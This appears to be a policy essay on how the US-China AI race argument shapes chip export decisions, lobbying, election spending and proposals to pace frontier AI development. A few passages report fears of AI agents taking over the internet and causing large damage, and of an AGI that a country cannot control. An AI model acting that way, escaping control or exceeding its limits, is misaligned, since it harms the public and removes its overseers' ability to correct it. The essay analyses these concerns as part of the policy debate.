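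The rule makes it harder to sell the American stack in other countries. Most buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses too, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company that wants its own data center may now have to wait for approval, and could turn to Huawei instead. Huang's argument is stronger in these countries than in China, because their governments aren't trying to keep American chips out.

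### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Smuggling undermines export controls. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but at the Senate hearing he said he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

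Senators questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China, and of risking national security for profit. Huang said he hadn't believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He acknowledged that recent news reports raised more questions, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with any government inquiry.

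In a carefully worded general denial, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert chips to China". Because the denial covers only what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if many of its chips reached China. It also leaves open whether Nvidia broke the law, because under the export regulations a seller can "know" something without being certain of it, if the seller is aware that it is highly probable or deliberately avoids finding out.

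CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identifies two more customers with Chinese owners. Chinese ownership could give China a route to the chips, but it doesn't prove that anyone sent them there. It is also unclear whether companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November broke the law. BIS asserts in its new rule that some earlier arrangements were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster considers this contestable.

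Nvidia has responded by creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help detect smuggled chips. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

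These are sensible steps, but Nvidia gets paid whether a server stays in Singapore or goes to Shanghai. It might lose a great deal if prosecutors proved that it knew about the diversion, but much less if it hadn't looked very hard. Outside checks are therefore more useful than additional staff at Nvidia.

The hearing didn't settle the matter. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas for Nvidia's board members. Lutnick's department had approved the H200 sales, and the committee authorized a subpoena for him if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

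### Lobbying and the bills in Congress

Nvidia's opponents on chip sales to China have mostly wanted the US to win the AI race. In 2025, members of both parties proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chips in China over the following year. It portrayed the proposal as the work of "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. But giving American AI developers priority for chips would, if anything, speed up American AI.

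Congress kept the measure out of that year's defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) calls this a huge win for the company. The SAFE Act, a proposal led by Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons, would go further. According to the finance site Parameter, the Commerce Department would have to reject all applications for 30 months to sell China chips more powerful than those it already allowed.

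In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on a campaign of almost $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct the association's lobbying. The association also represents other chip companies, so the campaign wasn't Nvidia's alone.

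CBS's total may not be exact. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's own lobbyists had reported spending $4.97 million in 2025, and couldn't trace $3.7 million of CBS's figure. Either way, the spending was small compared with what was at stake, as Nvidia now makes $10.5 million in profit about every 20 minutes.

Nvidia's money and access have not always gotten it what it wanted. Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago delayed restrictions on the H20 by only a few days, and months of lobbying for the H200 did not get Beijing to accept it. But Nvidia persuaded an administration that often talks about beating China to allow sales of a much better chip than China could legally buy before.

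### Can a supplier want both speed and sales?

A pause and a chip sale can do the same damage to the American lead. If buying American chips makes Chinese progress faster by a fraction q for T months, the lead shrinks by

q × T.

Sales that speed China up by 25% for a year therefore shorten the US lead by three months, as much as a three-month pause during which China copies nothing. If the speedup is only 5%, the lead shrinks by about 18 days. Nobody has a good estimate of the speedup, q, but it is probably much smaller than the percentage increase in China's chips, given how well Chinese companies have done with so few. Still, anyone who opposes a short pause because China would catch up should want an estimate before approving the sales.

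Huang gave a partial answer in his testimony. He thinks the US should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. China would receive older chips, which would limit the immediate harm, and Nvidia would take revenue from Huawei.

Suppose chip sales speed up China's AI progress by 10% for two years, but a weaker Huawei then slows it by 20% for three. The US would lose 2.4 months of its lead and then gain 7.2, for a net gain of 4.8 months.

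Selling chips makes sense only if the race lasts long enough for Huawei's lost sales to matter. In this example, if someone builds superintelligence after two years, the US will have helped its rival and received nothing in return. But in a long race, a three-month pause does little harm because there is time to make up for it. A pause is most dangerous in a short race, when selling chips is dangerous too.

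Someone who expects a long race can still consistently support the sales and oppose a pause. But they can't claim that a pause would be a disaster, so a fairly small gain in safety would justify one.

Huang could avoid this problem by defining victory differently. He says the US is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". If winning means having the most customers, the US would lose the race by refusing to sell to China, and might also lose it by slowing down. But losing customers is far less serious than being at the mercy of a hostile superpower, so preventing it justifies much less risk. Scott rejected this definition at the hearing, saying the race "is not simply about market share".

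Huang could instead argue from prosperity alone, without mentioning China, as he did on CBS in September. That argument doesn't conflict with selling chips to China, but also telling senators that America must win does.

Amodei's combination of export controls and pacing is easier to defend, since the controls would preserve the lead that pacing reduces. He has his own commercial interest in them, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips. In April, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By November, Beijing had kept Nvidia out of most of that market anyway.

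## How AI developers and investors use the argument against regulation

AI developers and their investors more often bring up the race with China to avoid a rule, while chipmakers do so to get permission to sell. The developers and investors tend to argue in the same steps. They claim that China is catching up, say that an existing or proposed American rule would help China, and ask the government to drop the rule, which it sometimes does.

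The argument is usually weakest where it connects China to a particular rule, because Chinese progress doesn't make the rule harmful. To show harm, a company needs to estimate how much time it would lose to the rule, as with OpenAI's complaint about copyright. It should also check that Chinese developers don't lose as much time to their own rules. Companies may be able to persuade Washington without this evidence. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

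### Where the story came from

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the race with China to get what they want from government. Liu's summary in Transformer starts in 2017, when Beijing published its national AI plan, and ends in 2026. It draws on congressional testimony, newspaper ads, white papers, companies' submissions to government and interviews with China specialists.

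Different groups have used the race argument to ask for very different policies. Facebook used it in 2018 to resist regulation. Defense contractors used it to ask for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US, and in 2022 his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal. Under President Biden, people who expected AGI soon used it to justify controls on chip exports. Under President Trump, developers and investors have used it to ask for fewer rules.

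OpenAI used the argument to ask for government money. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials as early as 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Investors can profit more directly from the race argument. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. The fund stands to gain if the US builds what he recommends. But people often bet on forecasts they believe, so the fund is also a sign that he meant what he wrote. Liu acknowledges that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns.

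Case histories like these can show that companies made the argument and that governments often gave them what they asked for, but not how much the argument contributed, because someone mentioned China in every case. A fairer test would include lobbying campaigns that succeeded without mentioning China and campaigns that mentioned it and failed. Ó hÉigeartaigh also had a firm view before the study came out. In an earlier paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he called the race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and said many of its promoters stood to benefit from investments and permissive regulation.

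Transformer, which published the summary, is also connected to the debate through its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist, and Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe has reason to welcome a study that discredits a popular argument against safety rules. But the article discloses this funding. It also describes how organizations the foundation supported, including RAND, helped spread the idea of a race under Biden, which a purely partisan account would probably have left out.

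*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by a research group called the AI Accountability Lab, examines 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fit their patterns of companies bending regulation to their own interests. The most common kind involved narratives about regulation, especially the claim that it "stifles innovation".

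The claim that regulation stifles innovation belongs to the prosperity half of the argument and doesn't depend on competition with a rival such as China. The sample may understate how often companies mention China, since three of the four events were European, and American lobbyists were mostly talking to the US government. Counting how often people use the argument doesn't show that it is wrong, and some regulation does stifle innovation.

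### Facial recognition and safety tests

Mark Zuckerberg made the argument as early as 2018, when he testified before the Senate after it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had tried to win the Chinese government's favour two years earlier, told the senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

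Zuckerberg was asking Congress to leave American companies room to experiment. The hearing was about whether Facebook had looked after its users' data, and China's progress in facial recognition had little bearing on that. Congress has left AI companies plenty of room since then. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that it was still divided and inactive on AI regulation in September 2026. But Congress fails to act on many subjects where nobody mentions China, so Zuckerberg's warning may not have made much difference.

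By 2024, opponents of AI safety regulation were using the argument. California's SB 1047 would have been the first American law to make developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website urging Californians to contact their representatives on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

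Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, which is a reasonable concern but unrelated to China. The campaign got the veto it wanted, but nobody outside the governor's office can say whether the warning about China helped.

Some witnesses before Congress used China as an example of bad regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the main themes in the testimony. It quotes Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, who agreed that something needed to be done but cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

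Senators have therefore heard two contradictory arguments against regulation. One is that American rules would help China because Chinese companies don't have to follow any. The other is that rules would make America more like China, where companies do have to follow them. Chinese rules are partly meant to make AI reflect the Communist Party's values, so Gupta had good reason not to want them in the US. But a company that says an American safety rule would help China ought to say which Chinese rules it is comparing it with.

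### OpenAI's submission and the AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Given the timing, R1 can't have been the reason for the decision. R1 is also weak evidence that the order had held anyone back, since a competitor can catch up with an unregulated company too. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stronger rules, calls the change in the US government's position a "total reversal".

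The administration then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI's March 2025 response mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The company wanted the government to speed up data center construction, use more AI itself and relax copyright restrictions on training data. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google used milder language, but wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

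Some of OpenAI's proposals have a clear connection to competition with China. For example, faster permits for data centers would help the US stay ahead if American developers can't get enough electricity and Chinese developers can. The case for copyright exemptions is weaker, and the case for more AI in government offices is mostly about efficiency. Because OpenAI uses competition with China to justify all of its proposals, that justification doesn't help readers decide which ones matter most.

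The administration's plan, published in July, called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centers faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for much of this, but so had other companies. Several of the officials in charge also came from the technology industry and probably agreed already. Sacks had invested in AI companies, including Musk's xAI. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

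The companies also changed their view of what winning required. In March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). By September, after the government had agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China, business leaders were praising the spread of American technology around the world. *Great Power Antinomies* distinguishes security officials who believe in a grand struggle with China from executives who support it when it suits their business. This distinction is a little too simple, since some executives seem sincere, but it helps explain how "winning the race" could justify keeping chips from China in spring and selling them by summer.

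The plan's opening sentence says the US is in a race to "achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant told the group that this language made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If so, the plan made tighter rules in China less likely while using China to justify looser rules in the US.

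### State laws and the midterms

Companies had no federal AI law to fight, so they turned to fighting state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, the US would lose the AI race to China. The ban didn't become law, but later that year President Trump issued an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI.

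The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China pull ahead. Kelly later accused Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted more international cooperation on AI, of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centers. A senator could support cooperation for ordinary reasons, which Chinese propaganda would not weaken.

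Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among the biggest donors.

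A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected with the network, on the condition that the money not go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million given to political groups by AI developers, their executives and investors before the midterms, including money from both sides.

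The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. As a state legislator, Bores had helped write New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future targeted him, and he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get a candidate who clearly agreed with it.

Both networks did badly in the November elections. The table shows spending and results for Bores's primary and several of the closest general election races, using figures from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran an ad promoting AI and warning about politicians who would regulate it.

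| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores, about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from groups linked to Leading the Future (White counts nearly $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
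| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

These results are a poor test of what voters thought about racing China. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans in close races therefore tended to lose regardless of who supported them. The same night's ballot measures on AI data centers are more informative. Voters rejected the data centers in 40 of 41 measures. People who might have to live near them were apparently not convinced that the country's lead or their own prosperity depended on building them.

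AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One of them, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president had supplied a lot of that money.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, so winning close races may not have been its main purpose. White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, thinks such groups give money to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty, and to make their own win record look better. How the winners vote on AI bills will show whether that strategy worked. The companies will also keep lobbying them. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026).

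### The order Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that would have created a voluntary framework for developers to share new models with the government before release. Officials were worried about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). A draft asked for up to 90 days of access before release and said that no license would be required, according to Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns*.

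Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks each spoke to Trump, and he called off the signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to the ceremony.

There are other explanations for the postponement. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some of its sources, several chief executives couldn't make it to the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who says the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is true, China was a justification for something he wanted to do anyway. The industry was also divided, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive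 order after tech industry pushback* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

A voluntary review seems unlikely to lose the race, because a company could decline a review it considered too burdensome. Opponents could reply that a company with government contracts doesn't feel free to decline. Ninety days is also a significant delay, since the shortest recent estimate puts the best Chinese model 93 days behind the American frontier. But a review before release would delay sales to customers while the developer could continue working on its next model, so the American lead in what laboratories can build would hardly change.

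Trump signed a revised order in early June. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The government gets no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). If the 90-day figure is right, opponents got the review period cut by two thirds but didn't stop the review.

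This is the clearest case of the argument affecting policy, because the president cited China as his reason and the rule then became weaker. Even so, the government gained a safety measure it hadn't had in April.

### Would fewer rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the belief behind these requests, which is that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He doesn't dispute that countries are competing over AI, but he argues that removing rules would help a country compete only if the lead it gained lasted, rules slowed developers down a lot, and the extra speed was worth more than the lost safety.

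Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests, but estimates of the lead in months also suggest that it is short. If a rival can match a new model within months, a country that gives up a safety rule to get the model sooner may permanently lose the protection in exchange for a brief advantage.

His claim about the cost of rules is less convincing. He argues that deregulation often slows innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found it generally had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. He also says environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But emissions rules create demand for cleaner cars, and AI testing rules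 don't create demand for a product to the same extent. It would be safer to say that good rules cost little than that they pay for themselves.

Abiri's best argument is about security, because a country's enemies can use its AI too. A state could spread propaganda in the US, or a terrorist could get help making a biological weapon, without winning any race. They only need a model that will help them, and it may well be American. He thinks that in the near term, removing rules on labeling and liability would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier. In the medium term, ending risk assessments of models and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA would put biological weapons within reach of more people. In the long term, a country that races without rules might deploy an AGI that it can't control.

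Combining this argument with the one about short leads creates a problem. If AI spreads as fast as Abiri says, an attacker who can't get help from a well-guarded American model can soon download a Chinese one and remove its safeguards. Fast diffusion therefore weakens the case for strict rules on American models as well as the case for racing, but not the case for rules that work whichever model the attacker uses. For example, a company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous order without knowing which AI helped design the DNA.

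A safeguard may be valuable even if its advantage is temporary. If the best American model can help build a weapon and the Chinese equivalent is six months away, safeguards on the American model give hospitals and governments six months to prepare. Supporters of racing value a lead of that length for making the US stronger, so they should also value using it to improve safety.

### Compliance costs and conflicting laws

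Supporters of light regulation have better arguments than the ones about China. One is that rules can cost small companies far more than large ones, relative to their size. If complying with a safety law costs any developer $5 million a year for lawyers, auditors and reports, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for a start-up that earns $50 million, which might reasonably decide not to develop AI.

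Lawmakers can avoid most of this by applying the rule only to the biggest developers. SB 1047 tried to do that, and Newsom gave its focus on large, expensive models as his reason for vetoing it. A growing company may try to stay just below the threshold, but that does much less harm than making every start-up comply.

The best figures on what safety costs, such as OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, come from big developers and describe the safety work itself. A law requiring this work would add little but paperwork for a company that already does it. The cost of a rule is therefore the cost of what it requires beyond what developers would do anyway, which is highest for the least careful ones.

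The complaint about state laws also has some merit. Following 50 different laws costs a company more in legal fees than following one, even if each of the 50 is sensible. But a company can sometimes comply with differing laws by following the strictest. If one state requires a report within 15 days of an accident and another requires it within 3, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 3 days. The serious difficulty arises when one state requires something that another forbids, because a company then can't sell the same product in both.

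A single national standard would solve the problem of differing state rules, as Leading the Future says, but Congress has not produced one. If the federal government overrides the states before agreeing on a standard, no binding rules will remain. A company that sincerely objects to differing state rules should be willing to say which federal rules it would accept instead. This objection does not depend on competition with China, since 50 sets of rules would be a nuisance even if the US had no rivals.

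### Who gains from a rule?

Garekar writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the September appeals for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. When Amodei set out his legislative plan in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Here the suspicion is that Anthropic, one of the leading AI firms, wants rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

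Anthropic has itself used the race argument, which makes it easier to suspect its motives. Amodei warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", under which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Two years later he asked everyone to slow down.

The two positions are compatible, but Amodei's warnings about China have made his request for pacing harder to grant. A senator who believes him about the danger of Chinese AI has a good reason to refuse. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. People who cited the race to win support for export controls helped popularize an argument that others now use against safety rules.

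Lawmakers could partly test Sacks's charge before passing a law. They could ask what the rule would cost companies of different sizes, and whether Anthropic would support an exemption for small ones. They could also check whether Anthropic opposes measures that would be expensive for it, such as liability for accidents. If the rule requires things Anthropic already does, the company may have written it to suit itself, but a careful developer would already be doing most of what a good safety law requires.

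If a law led to regulatory capture, fewer new developers should start up, the leading companies' share of sales should grow and prices should rise, compared with similar markets that had no such law. If large and small companies grew as before, Sacks would have been wrong. Both he and Amodei could say in advance which results would change their minds.

A waiting period between model generations would be an odd way to keep out small competitors, because the companies at the frontier would have to wait first. Suppose Anthropic reaches the threshold a month before another developer and must then wait three months. The second developer will overtake Anthropic if it doesn't have to wait. If it must also wait three months, Anthropic keeps its one-month lead but doesn't increase it. A start-up that is years away from the threshold wouldn't have to wait yet, and may find it easier to catch up while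 the leaders do. Start-ups are in more danger from expensive audits, or from a licensing system that requires them to prove a model is safe before they have the money to do it.

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks called Trump in May, when Zuckerberg and Musk ran companies that the order would have affected, and the review that came out was apparently much shorter. Leading the Future's donors want light rules for an industry they have invested heavily in. Even if Sacks is right about Amodei, he may have taken part in a more successful attempt at capture himself.

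The argument may have the most influence over who enforces the rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration has circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization for the companies that make the most advanced models. Developers understand their own models better than officials do, so such a body might write more practical rules. It might also let the leading companies set standards that they can easily meet but others would struggle to, and then cite those standards to oppose stricter laws.

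## Slowing without giving up the lead

Someone can regard China as a dangerous rival and still want frontier AI to develop more slowly, because there are ways to slow down that don't require Americans to trust the Chinese government. The US could use up part of its lead, American companies could slow down together, or Washington and Beijing could agree on limits and check that both sides keep them.

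### Spending part of the lead

By June 2026, Anthropic was arguing that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). According to Scientific American, the company planned to ask governments, researchers and rival developers whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

Amodei went further in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of OpenAI's Hugging Face accident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits, and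 democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

In November he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would have five parts, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026):

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block both releases and internal training.
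- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies can't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would cost a company less than a pause of the same length, because its researchers could carry on with their older models. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days sets the company back by

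W × (1 − 1/g) days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore slows progress only slightly if AI barely helps with research, but is close to a full pause if AI is improving itself explosively. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he doesn't see the cause for concern, so he should expect the rule to do little harm.

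Nobody knows g for the next generation of models. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gain from one model to the next is probably smaller than that. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but the company's models aren't improving eight times as fast.

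Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which by this reckoning might set it back three days. It has made a bigger sacrifice by putting off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay that Amodei calls "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is also moving more than 100 people to safety work, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have minded much. But Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and the gap between 14 days and 90 suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept as a law for everyone.

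All this is compatible with Amodei's opposition to a unilateral pause. He thinks the US is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and wants it to use some of that lead, but not all of it, to slow down. Tighter export controls would slow China down too. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said in December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

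His plan depends on the size of the US lead. If the lead is only 93 days, the shortest recent estimate, and each new model doubles the speed of research, two 90-day waits would use up nearly all of it unless China slowed down too. A nine-month lead and a 25% speedup per model would allow the US about 15 such waits.

### Agreement among companies

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 12, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's appeal within hours. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued those three companies and Anthropic, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their evidence is mainly the executives' public statements.

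A company can praise a competitor's essay without promising to follow it, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior isn't enough to prove an agreement. But if the companies did make a pact, they would have trouble defending it on safety grounds. In 1978 the court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court didn't accept this as a defense.

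Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Within days, Altman said OpenAI was already collaborating with Anthropic and Google, according to Gonzalez.

AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some people who distrust the industry agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose other rules for the companies' safety talks.

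They have reason to be suspicious. Executives who may legally discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices. It would be safer to let companies share test methods and accident reports while an official is present, but not to let them agree on release dates.

A law would avoid the antitrust problem. Even the plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If Congress required a 90-day wait, each company would be obeying the law instead of following an agreement with its competitors, and a company that would have refused to join such an agreement would have to wait too.

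Evaluators also need legal backing. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank, while METR has no such power over Anthropic. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Under Amodei's November proposal, testers could block a model, which answers the point about punishment.

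For now the companies have only made promises. On September 29, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

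### Agreement between governments

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The ability to slow down is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another commenter liked the proposal but had "no idea" how to do it or how to measure the speed.

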